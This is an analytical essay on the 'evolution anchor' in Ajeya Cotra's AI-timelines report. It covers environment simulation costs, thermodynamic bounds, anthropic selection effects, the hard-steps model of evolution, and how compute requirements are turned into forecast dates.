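Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the surroundings as well as the brains. Computing how a neuron will fire requires computing what the animal senses. Similarly, a computer training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. A Go board takes very little computation to simulate, but it is unclear how rich a world has to be before intelligence can evolve in it. Sempere's examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to an Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere, which might be far beyond current supercomputers.

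Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation it would take to run such worlds for a billion years. Minecraft would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP and an existing model of the atmosphere 4 × 10^29, both negligible compared with 10^41. But neither world would be adequate, because one copy of Minecraft cannot hold 10^21 worms and a weather model contains no soil, food or predators.

A commenter on Sempere's post asked how good the simulated environment could be without changing the total much. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment makes no difference to an estimate this rough. The Earth's surface is 5 × 10^14 square metres, so every square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A square ten metres on a side would get about 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what a high-end graphics card provides. The commenter thought this was probably enough. The programmers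 could also choose a smaller planet, or move computing power away from places where nothing lives.

Dividing the budget among the animals leaves only a few thousand FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. Giving every worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would add seven orders of magnitude and bring the total to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that worms matter much and preferred a good card for each of ten billion human-sized creatures, which fits within the original budget. That may be right for the last few million years, but for most of the period Cotra counts, no such creatures existed and the animals that were evolving were small.

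Sempere, who had not specified how large the world needed to be, accepted the calculation as a starting point but doubted some of its steps. Animals and weather cross from one square to the next, so keeping the edges consistent takes extra computation unless the world is divided into closed rooms. A program that neglects empty regions also needs memory to keep them consistent for when an animal returns.

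The commenter also granted that the run would take far too long, but thought this did not matter in a thought experiment. The reply was that the amount of compute then stops predicting the date, because a project has to be able to use the compute as well as buy it. The problem arises even if only the brains are simulated. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer has to run each brain a billion times faster than real time. If a neuron changes state 100 times per simulated second, that makes 10^11 steps per real second, each of which depends on the one before. Processors run at a few billion cycles a second, so even at one step per cycle the run would take some 30 years, and extra processors would not shorten it.

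Cotra had considered the environment in her report and thought the model would still use most of the computation. Supplying text, images and code takes almost none. Programs that play video games used about as much computation as the games themselves, and she expected the programs' use to grow faster than the games'. If a system needs other intelligent creatures around it, copies of the same system can fill those roles. Shulman and Bostrom also favour an artificial test, one that rewards abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes and sharp eyesight.

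These are good reasons to think that engineers could do without a simulated Earth, but they are weaker support for treating 10^41 as an upper bound. That bound is persuasive because evolution has already produced intelligence once, and it did so with real soil, weather and predators that nobody had to simulate. Replacing them with a set of puzzles means guessing what the search needs. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest world that would be good enough. They gave up partly because their answer would have rested on what they supposed evolution might have taken rather than on what it did take.

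The commenter eventually conceded this. A few extra orders of magnitude matter little if 10^41 is treated as a loose guide, and Cotra gave this estimate only a tenth of the weight in her forecast, but anyone who relies on it as a ceiling has to add them. Another participant pointed out that the computation needed to simulate an environment may also fall more slowly than the computation needed to train a network, since the figures for algorithmic progress come from training networks.

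Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a review of Cotra's report in which Jennifer Lin adds two requirements for rerunning evolution, without quantifying either. The first is bodies, because natural selection acts on brains only through what an animal does. The second is a range of possible designs as wide as the one evolution explored. Brains have more complicated wiring than the neural networks of 2020, and the wiring changes during an animal's life. If the search includes no design that can be intelligent, no amount of computation will find one.

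### Simulating every molecule

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose thinks counting neurons is a mistake in principle. Counting what the brain does makes sense for a child's learning, because learning improves the brain, but evolution improves DNA. An animal's neurons affect whether its DNA is passed on only by helping the animal survive and breed, and its heart, its gut and the weather also affect its survival and breeding. On this view, a true upper bound on the computation has to cover all of them, and the blogger proposes simulating all life and its surroundings molecule by molecule.

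The calculation allows one FLOP per second for each atom:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP

The post gives the answer as 10^70, which doesn't match its own inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to a typing error. But it affects the argument, because the post describes the result as about 10^30 times Cotra's estimate, while its inputs make it only 10^19 times as large.

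The inputs are doubtful. Ahuja and Schmidt object that one FLOP per second is almost certainly too little for an atom, because atoms interact and the computation needed therefore grows faster than the number of atoms. They also think the factor of a million, which covers everything other than people, is arbitrary. With better figures, the total could easily exceed 10^60.

The larger problem is that the calculation assumes more physical detail than a simulation of evolution would need. A heart matters as much as a brain to an animal's survival, but a programmer can write a rule that the animal dies when its heart fails, without simulating every molecule of the muscle. Shulman and Bostrom agree that complete microphysical accuracy would require an utterly infeasible amount of computation, but they see little reason to require such accuracy. The blogger does not expect AI developers to need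 this much computation either, and offers the figure as a reason to be less certain about when AI will be built.

### What the Sun's energy allows

We can put an upper bound on evolution's computation without deciding which creatures to count. All computation uses energy, and nearly all the energy available to life has come from the Sun. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, uses this in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* to argue for an upper bound of about 10^45 FLOP.

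The bound rests on Landauer's principle, a result in physics. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it has to release at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Real machines are nowhere near it. According to *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a naive application of the limit gives about 10^-19 joules for an operation on 32-bit numbers, and current chips use about 10^-11, or a hundred million times as much.

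Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's steps. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year and radiates the same amount back into space. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of deep space, that would pay for 10^47 bit erasures a year. Erdil then makes four deductions:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times dearer and removes two orders of magnitude.
- A FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three.
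- Physical systems do not operate at the Landauer limit, which removes four or five.
- Most of the Earth's energy has nothing to do with evolution, which removes another two or three.

The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The total would be 10^46 FLOP with the smallest deductions and 10^43 with the largest.

One commenter argued that brains are much closer to the physical limits than this if you count the energy needed to send signals along wires. Erdil replies in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that a loose bound is easier to justify for a poorly understood physical process. He thinks a tighter bound would differ by about five orders of magnitude.

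Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the upper bound by keeping the Earth's energy budget but replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human being. They assumed that a person gets more computation per joule than the Earth does on average. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy consumption of the brain alone, and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using that of the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate.

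The written explanation does not account for these numbers. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP. The Earth takes in 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years, which would power 2 × 10^47 FLOP at that efficiency. The spreadsheet behind the revision, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, arrives at 6 × 10^40 FLOP, so it must contain further deductions that reduce the total by a factor of about three million, equivalent to assuming that only one joule in three million went into computation.

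A fraction of that size is believable. Plants capture about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, animals eat a small part of what the plants store, and most animals spend only a few per cent of their energy on their nerves. Together, these factors multiply to roughly one part in a million. The energy argument therefore supports Cotra's figure as a count of the computation nervous systems have done. But this support depends on the estimated fraction, and an error of a factor of ten or a hundred in it would matter more than the difference between 2 × 10^40 and 10^41.

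The energy available to evolution does not settle how much computation it would take to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Predicting the path of a falling leaf takes a lot of arithmetic, for example, though the leaf computes nothing. Rerunning evolution at the molecular level is an extreme case. At 300 kelvin, the Earth's entire energy budget for a billion years would be enough for only about 10^54 bit erasures, so even a perfect computer that erased only one bit per operation could not use it to perform the 10^60 FLOP required.

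A literal rerun of evolution is far beyond anything people could do. At 10^-11 joules per FLOP, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take 10^30 joules, or all the energy the Earth takes in over 250,000 years. With hardware as efficient as the brain, it would still take 500 years' worth of that energy. If AI depended on repeating all of evolution's computation, the obstacle would be physical as well as financial. One rerun might not be enough, since all these totals cover the history of a single planet, where intelligence may have evolved by luck.

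### Why natural selection is a wasteful search

Natural selection favours intelligence only when it leads to more offspring, and a larger brain often doesn't, because it consumes energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom add that dangerous surroundings make this worse. An animal that is likely to die within weeks gains little from learning better, so a mutation that improves learning spreads slowly, which delays later mutations that build on it. An engineer can select for intelligence alone and keep candidates that develop slowly.

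Much of the selection during evolution had nothing to do with brains. Parasites evolve ways around an animal's immune system, the immune system evolves a defence, and this can continue indefinitely without making either side more intelligent. Cotra's count includes all the neural activity of the animals involved.

Natural selection is also noisy, because survival depends partly on luck, and even a clever animal can drown. By a standard result in population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1% more offspring has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. It usually disappears by chance within a few generations, so the same mutation has to arise about 50 times, on average, before it lasts. Cotra thinks that engineers could design much less noisy tests of exactly the behaviour they want. They could also keep a copy of every promising candidate, so that none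 is lost by accident.

She makes a similar point about population size, which in nature depends on the available food and space, not on what would make a search efficient. If 10^12 worms would have served as well as 10^21, the computation needed falls from 10^41 to 10^32 FLOP. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because a smaller population produces fewer mutations in each generation and may need more generations to find a good one.

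Evolution can also get stuck. In vertebrate eyes, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. Octopus eyes have no such hole, but vertebrates cannot evolve that design through small steps that are each an improvement. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to notice when a search has stalled in this way. The engineers could then have it try larger changes for a while, or set a series of gradually harder tests so that the next step is always within reach.

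Finally, mutations that always kill their carriers keep appearing generation after generation, because natural selection has no record of past failures. A programmer could list these mutations and stop the program from producing them. The program could also learn from patterns in its failures, which natural selection cannot do. For example, if several changes to one part of a design have turned out badly, a similar change probably will too.

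None of this shows how much computation an engineer would save. The savings overlap, so one cannot simply multiply them, and nobody has run a search for general intelligence that would show how large each one is. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that engineers could cut the computation by many orders of magnitude, but they find no good basis for even a rough estimate. They write that, for all they know, the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders.

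Cutting Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, and cutting it by 10 leaves 10^31, about the lowest of her median estimates for training a neural network. Cutting it by 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, which a human brain performs in about ten seconds and which is too little to test a single candidate properly. A cut that large is possible only if repeating evolution would take far more computation than Cotra estimates. If it took 4 × 10^51 FLOP, the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, the same cut would leave 4 × 10^26, about 20 times Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4.

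## Does our having evolved show that the search can succeed?

If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, even on planets like ours, a project that used 10^41 FLOP to rerun it would probably produce only simple simulated animals, such as worms. We can't easily tell from Earth how often evolution fails, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it succeeded.

### The argument from evolution to AI

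The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short version of the argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries. He argues for the second premise by saying that evolution has no foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to find the same thing much faster. He admits that a critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, so he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but a critic who thinks evolution was that lucky can now deny the first. Chalmers finds the first premise plausible anyway, though he does not estimate how much luck evolution had.

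Shulman and Bostrom give the assumption about luck a premise of its own:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.
5. So engineers will build human-level AI before too long.

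"Non-hard" means that small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a version in which engineers rerun evolution on fast computers instead of finding their own solution. This version replaces the third and fourth premises with a claim about future computing power, but it still needs the second.

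The third premise is also open to doubt. In his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that people have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are hard for evolution. He concludes that a problem is at most as hard for us as it is for evolution. Bacteria are a counterexample, since no engineer can build a self-reproducing machine as small and cheap. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the case for human ingenuity has to come from outside the argument. They add that someone confident enough in engineers to expect them to solve even the problems that defeat evolution would not need evolution as evidence.

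### What every civilisation would find

Shulman and Bostrom contrast non-hard intelligence with a case in which workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10^1000 ever produces a human-level mind. The inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, as would the inhabitants of every successful planet in a universe where such minds evolve routinely. We therefore cannot tell which kind of universe we live in from the fact that we evolved alone. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

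Most other products of evolution do not raise this problem. Bats and dolphins use sonar, and Shulman notes that we would probably not see sonar on Earth if it were very hard to evolve, since people could have evolved without it. Moravec compared AI to aircraft, because birds had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built a flying machine. But birds are better evidence about flight than we are about intelligence, because people would have been here to wonder about flight even if birds had not existed, whereas nobody would be here to wonder about intelligence if it had not evolved.

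### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this kind of bias. Two leading proposals give different answers in an example that Shulman and Bostrom use. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know the set-up, and you find that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

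Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. If this class contains everyone God creates, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your number, because everybody is in your position either way. A random person is certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads, but has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%, after tails. Your room number is 100 times as likely after heads, so learning it raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 100/101.

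The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. You take the ordinary probability of each outcome and multiply it by the number of people who would be in your situation. Before you see the number, that gives

heads : tails = (1/2 × 10) : (1/2 × 1,000) = 1 : 100

so tails is 100 times as likely. After you see it, ten people are in your situation on either outcome, and the odds return to even.

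The same calculations apply to evolution. Suppose someone starts out thinking easy and hard evolution are equally likely. If they use SSA with a reference class of evolved civilisations, the fact that we evolved doesn't change the odds, because every member of the class evolved in both cases. If they use SIA, easy evolution becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it would produce that many times more planets with observers like us.

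Almost no evidence could overturn odds like these. If biologists found data that were a trillion trillion times as likely if intelligence is hard to evolve than if it is easy, the odds in favor of easy evolution would fall only from 10^1000 to 10^976. Shulman and Bostrom remark that a believer in SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

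However, SIA does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took some 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet, and nobody from elsewhere had settled here first. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves in that position. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

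Many people distrust a rule that settles a biological question without biological evidence. Even more strangely, if you give any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. Its defenders can accept that result or blame it on careless use of infinity. They can also object that SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class. In the coin example, if the class contains only people who find themselves in the first ten rooms, you learn nothing about the coin from your room number. The choice of class no longer matters when SSA is combined with SIA.

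Resting a forecast on either rule alone would be unwise. Someone who gives SIA a 50% chance of being right can only halve the worry that evolution was lucky, because the other 50% still depends on SSA and the evidence from Earth.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Under SSA, we should expect every innovation our evolution required to have happened at least once, however unlikely it was. The selection effect gives us no reason to expect that it happened twice, or in animals that are not our ancestors. Repeated, independent evolution of the same ability, which biologists call convergent evolution, is therefore evidence that the ability is not too hard to evolve.

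The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from it, but octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Our lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. A review that Shulman and Bostrom cite compares elephants' intelligence with that of the great apes.

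These animals are strong evidence against the idea that memory, learning and tool use require extraordinary luck to evolve once simple nervous systems exist. Hard evolution could still be true in some other way, but each way the evidence rules out should lower our overall confidence in it.

The evidence about what came before the common ancestor is weaker. All these animals inherited their neurons from it, and nervous systems of that kind evolved only once, so they may have been extremely unlikely to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that allowed its descendants to evolve large brains. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which those animals' common ancestor already had. Luck that affected the whole planet would also have helped every lineage at once. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs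 made it easier for bigger brains to evolve, crows and elephants benefited from the same accident as our ancestors.

The evidence also does not extend to human intelligence, since no other living species has it. An octopus might solve problems with methods that do not extend to language or science, just as a chess program's methods work only for chess. But the lack of a second human-level species is not strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following. People have already driven many species to extinction, including, according to Shulman and Bostrom, all the other hominids.

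Shulman considers three possible conclusions: that human-level intelligence evolves easily from simple nervous systems, that a very unlikely step lies between crows or chimpanzees and people, or that the common ancestor happened to have a brain design that could be extended. We cannot tell from the animals alone which is right.

### The mathematics of hard steps

The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and in a little over a billion years the brightening Sun will probably have boiled away its oceans. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that these numbers suggest intelligence is probably rare. The time intelligence takes to evolve on a typical planet could be anything from millions of years to trillions of trillions. It would be a coincidence if it were close to the few billion years for which a planet stays habitable. If it were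 much shorter, we would expect to have evolved early in the Earth's history, but we evolved late. The remaining possibility is that it is much longer, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

Carter then asked how many unlikely steps there could have been. A hard step is one whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom explain the idea with an analogy from Hanson. A burglar has one hour to open five locks in sequence, and guesses combinations at random without remembering earlier guesses. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar nearly always fails, but you hear only about the successes. In those, the two easy locks open quickly, and the other three take similar times, because no lock can have taken longer than the hour. Even if one of those three took a million years on average, it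 would open within about 20 minutes in a typical success.

To put this into symbols, let T be the time for which a planet is habitable, and let τ_i be the average wait for step i once the previous steps are complete. If there are n steps and each τ_i is much longer than T, the chance of completing them all by some time t is approximately

P(t) = t^n / (n! × τ_1 × τ_2 × … × τ_n)

Here n! is the number of orders in which n events can happen, and only one of those orders is right. Among planets that succeed at some point before T, the fraction that have done so by time t is P(t) divided by P(T), which is

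(t / T)^n

All the waiting times have cancelled out, so we cannot tell from the dates of the steps on a successful planet whether a hard step takes ten billion years on average or ten quadrillion. The steps are distributed like n points placed at random in a habitable period of length T. The average gap between neighbouring steps is T/(n + 1), and so is the average time left after the last step.

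Life's early start on Earth does not show that life is common, although people often infer that it does. *A Lonely Universe*, in the journal *Inference*, illustrates the inference by comparing the habitable period to a 50-minute experiment in which life solves its first puzzle almost at once. Hanson (1998) argues that the reasoning would be sound if someone had picked the Earth at random, but nobody asks the question on planets without intelligent life. With seven hard steps, the first would come within 400 million years on roughly two in five successful planets, no matter how difficult it was.

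The number of steps does affect the dates. People appeared about four-fifths of the way through a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, so t/T is about 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Average time left after the last step | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 21% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 1% |
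| 100 | 0.05 billion years | 2 in 10 billion |

Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven hard steps. Ten steps would still finish this early 11% of the time, so seven is not a sharp limit, but the model rules out hundreds. An asteroid could also wipe out the only creatures that had completed a step. Shulman and Bostrom think such extinctions would make the model underestimate the number of steps, though probably not by much.

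### Could the last step have been a hard one?

If there were only a few hard steps, spread over billions of years, we should not expect several of them in our recent past. Suppose there were seven, and the last led directly to people. The other six should be scattered over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is below 1%, and the chance that any falls in the roughly 70 million years since the first primates is about 9%. Shulman therefore allows at most one hard step since then.

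But the timing argument allows one recent hard step, and one could be enough to ruin the forecast. An observer who exists only because of a final hard step will find that it happened recently. The argument does count against a hard final step that depended on other recent developments, because a hard step usually comes hundreds of millions of years after whatever it needs. If the step required an ape's brain, for instance, evolution completed it suspiciously soon after apes appeared.

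*Computation complexity of AGI design* tries to avoid this difficulty by arguing that designing general intelligence may be computationally intractable, and that evolution managed it only through the selection effect. It divides intelligence into an "easy" module, which natural selection can improve step by step, and a "hard" module, which appeared by luck in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee. The easy module then adapted rapidly to the hard one, which would explain why the rest of human evolution was so quick. The post's best candidate for something the hard module needed is the hand, which it dates to 100 million years ago. If there were seven hard steps, the probability of a gap that short before the last one is about 13%, so the timing does not rule this account out.

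There is little evidence for this story, though. Nobody has identified the hard module, and the case for it rests on loose analogies with problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. One commenter objected that chimpanzees already show self-awareness and an understanding of other minds, which would put the step earlier. The author later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". The story does show that dates cannot rule out a single piece of extreme luck late in our evolution.

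### Were there any hard steps at all?

Carter's model treats evolution as a search that goes on at the same rate until it succeeds. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that evolution took so long mainly because the early Earth could not support people or some of the creatures that had to come before them, such as complex cells and animals. They argue that conditions changed over billions of years, for example as oxygen levels rose, and that each new form of life evolved fairly soon after the planet could support it. If so, people evolved neither early nor late but "on time", as Mills and colleagues put it.

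If they are right, the long delay before people appeared doesn't suggest that intelligence is improbable. Carter's coincidence also matters much less, since the planet's chemistry would have determined the timing. Astronomers might be able to test the proposal. Centauri Dreams explains that, if there are no hard steps, Earth-like planets of different ages should show the whole range of atmospheres that the Earth has had.

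Hanson disagrees in *Life Without Hard Steps?* He grants that any one of the known transitions might have had to wait for the right conditions, but argues that such waits do not explain the overall pattern. The gaps between the great transitions are similar in length to each other and to the time that remains before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The hard-steps model predicts both facts, but if chemistry determined the timing, there would be no reason for the gaps to match the remaining lifetime of the oceans. He also thinks that the emptiness of the sky needs an explanation. By his estimate, a civilisation that expands visibly through space appears only about once per million galaxies. Without hard steps, some other enormous obstacle must make such civilisations this rare, and he later added that the paper he was criticising does not identify one.

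Hanson's point about the gaps is good, but it rests on little data. There are only a handful of transitions, biologists chose which ones to count, and their dates are uncertain. The time remaining is uncertain too, since Mills and colleagues estimate that life will end in 1.0 billion years, give or take half a billion. If only half a billion years remain, the match with the earlier gaps is less impressive, and even 20 hard steps would have finished this early about 12% of the time. Hanson's argument from the empty sky is stronger, but it concerns the total improbability of expanding civilisations. The obstacle could lie before the first neuron, or in the future, and have nothing to do with how hard it is to evolve a mind.

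The dispute matters less for forecasting AI than for the search for aliens. If Mills and colleagues are right about every transition, no luck was needed. If they are right about only some, the waiting takes up part of the habitable period, which leaves less time for hard steps and lowers the limit on how many there could have been.

A different kind of luck would not show up in either side's evidence. Hanson calls it a "try-once" step, in which life settles into one of several possible states and stays there, whether or not it was the right one. Shulman and Bostrom described an example in 2012. Suppose nervous systems evolve easily, but most early designs can never evolve into a human-level brain, and whichever design comes first crowds out the rest. A lucky planet would then develop on the same timetable as an unlucky one, and its octopuses and crows would all be clever because they inherited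 the lucky design.

### What luck adds to the computation

If one rerun of evolution produces intelligence with probability p, engineers who repeat it until it succeeds will need 1/p reruns on average. If evolution succeeds on one planet in a thousand, the compute required rises from 10^41 to 10^44 FLOP. If it succeeds on one in 10^1000, no computer could ever carry out the search.

Erdil, who proposed the energy limit on evolution's computation, noticed that starting again is a poor strategy when the difficulty consists of hard steps, because each new run has to complete all of them, while a longer run keeps the steps it has completed. By the formula for P(t), the chance of success with n hard steps grows as the time to the power n. He used an estimate from Hanson's work that expanding civilisations start about a billion light years apart, which implies roughly one success for every 10^20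 planets. With ten hard steps, a run 100 times as long has 100^10, or 10^20, times the chance of success. In general, accounting for luck adds about 20/n orders of magnitude to the length of the run needed.

| Hard steps, all equally difficult | Orders of magnitude added | Search compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |
| 4 | 5 | 10^46 |
| 3 | 7 | 10^48 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |

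In their table of criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to Erdil an adjustment of up to six orders of magnitude, which gives a range from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. Under the rule above, six orders of magnitude correspond to between three and four hard steps, which is reasonable given the timing evidence.

The longer run need not take more real time, because engineers could simulate 100 planets in parallel and, whenever one completed a step, copy its creatures to the other 99. A try-once step takes more work, because if it fails the engineers would have to go back and try another design.

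The increase could be much larger than six orders of magnitude, however, because the rule assumes that all the steps are equally difficult, which gives the smallest increase for a given number of steps. If one step accounts for most of the improbability, the search has to wait for that step, and the increase could approach 20 orders of magnitude however many other steps there are. We cannot tell from the dates whether one step was that improbable, because the waiting times cancel out of the formula. Erdil also pointed out that in an infinite universe the odds against our evolving could be far longer than 10^20 to 1.

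However, engineers have to repeat only the lucky steps that produced brains. Life's origin and the first complex cells may have been wildly improbable, but a computer program needs neither. If all the hard steps came before the first nervous systems, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP needs no adjustment for luck. The animal evidence makes this more plausible, since it suggests that evolution needed no great luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's. It doesn't rule out luck in the original design of nervous systems or in the final steps from clever animals to people, and either could still matter to a search for AI.

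## How do forecasters turn a compute requirement into a date?

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's figure for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, is 14.3 orders of magnitude larger. To predict when a search of that size will be possible, a forecaster has to assume how fast the largest affordable run will grow, and reasonable assumptions give dates more than 80 years apart.

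### Extending the trend

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold every year, roughly its recent pace, it gains 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and reaches 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. If it grows only as fast as the hardware trend that Shulman and Bostrom quoted in 2012, one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, it takes 96 years.

The faster trend includes rising budgets as well as better chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, spending on computation for machine learning had for a decade grown much faster than hardware prices fell. Suppose the 2025 run cost a billion dollars. Hardware that improves at Shulman and Bostrom's rate gives 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the budget would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year for the run to grow fivefold. The largest run would then cost 1% of annual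 US output by about 2030, and all of it by about 2034. A run of 10^41 FLOP would cost nearly 2 × 10^20 dollars, about six million times annual US output.

Growth therefore has to slow long before the fivefold trend reaches evolution's total. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that growth then slows from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold by 2058. The table applies his rates and several others to the 2025 run.

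| Growth of the largest run | Years to reach 10^41 FLOP | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year throughout | 20 | 2046 |
| 3.6-fold a year throughout | 26 | 2051 |
| Fivefold until a run costs 1% of US output, then cheaper hardware and 3% economic growth | 73 | About 2099 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's hardware trend, with a flat budget | 96 | 2121 |
| Kwa's rates, staying at 1.25-fold after 2058 | 104 | About 2130 |

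If somebody has since trained a system with ten times as much computation as the largest run assumed here, the fastest forecast moves only 1.4 years earlier, whereas the limit on spending adds about half a century. All five rows also assume that the search will always need 10^41 FLOP, which is unrealistic because researchers keep finding ways to train systems with less.

### What Cotra's model requires

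Cotra gave probabilities to six hypotheses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, rather than relying on evolution alone. She also allowed for the requirement to fall over time.

The lifetime hypothesis starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up. She raised this a thousandfold, mainly because programs learn much less efficiently than people. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, for example, needed 10,000 lifetimes' worth of experience to learn one game. Three neural-network hypotheses assume a network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. They use the training formula with different values of H, the time before the system gets a usable signal of success. H runs from a second to about 17 minutes in the short-horizon version, from 17 minutes to 12 days in the medium one, and from 12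 days to 32 years in the long one. The genome hypothesis also uses long horizons, but assumes the network has only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The last hypothesis is the evolution anchor.

Cotra treated the long-horizon hypothesis as a "naive" default that errs on the side of caution. It assumes a network of ordinary design and no shortcut for teaching skills that take months to show results. She put the chance that it or something requiring less computation would work at 80%, and raised this to 90% when she included the evolution anchor. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total is too little. She thought somebody could defend 25%, but she did not see how they could defend 50%. One of her reasons was that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution performed in a second. If engineers needed as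 much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

She also took into account that no company had yet built a transformative system. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, and many companies could have paid far more. If that much computation were enough for a transformative system, one of them would probably have built one already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and 10% of the short-horizon one's, but hardly affected the others.

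### What a project could afford

Three trends determine when a project can pay for each requirement. Epoch AI gives the assumptions for two of them in its guide to the model. The model assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million. It also assumes that spending on the largest run doubles every two years from 2025, until it reaches 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. The 1% ceiling is based on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

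The third trend is algorithmic progress, which halves the compute requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. The lifetime requirement can fall by at most two orders of magnitude, and the evolution requirement by at most five, from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP.

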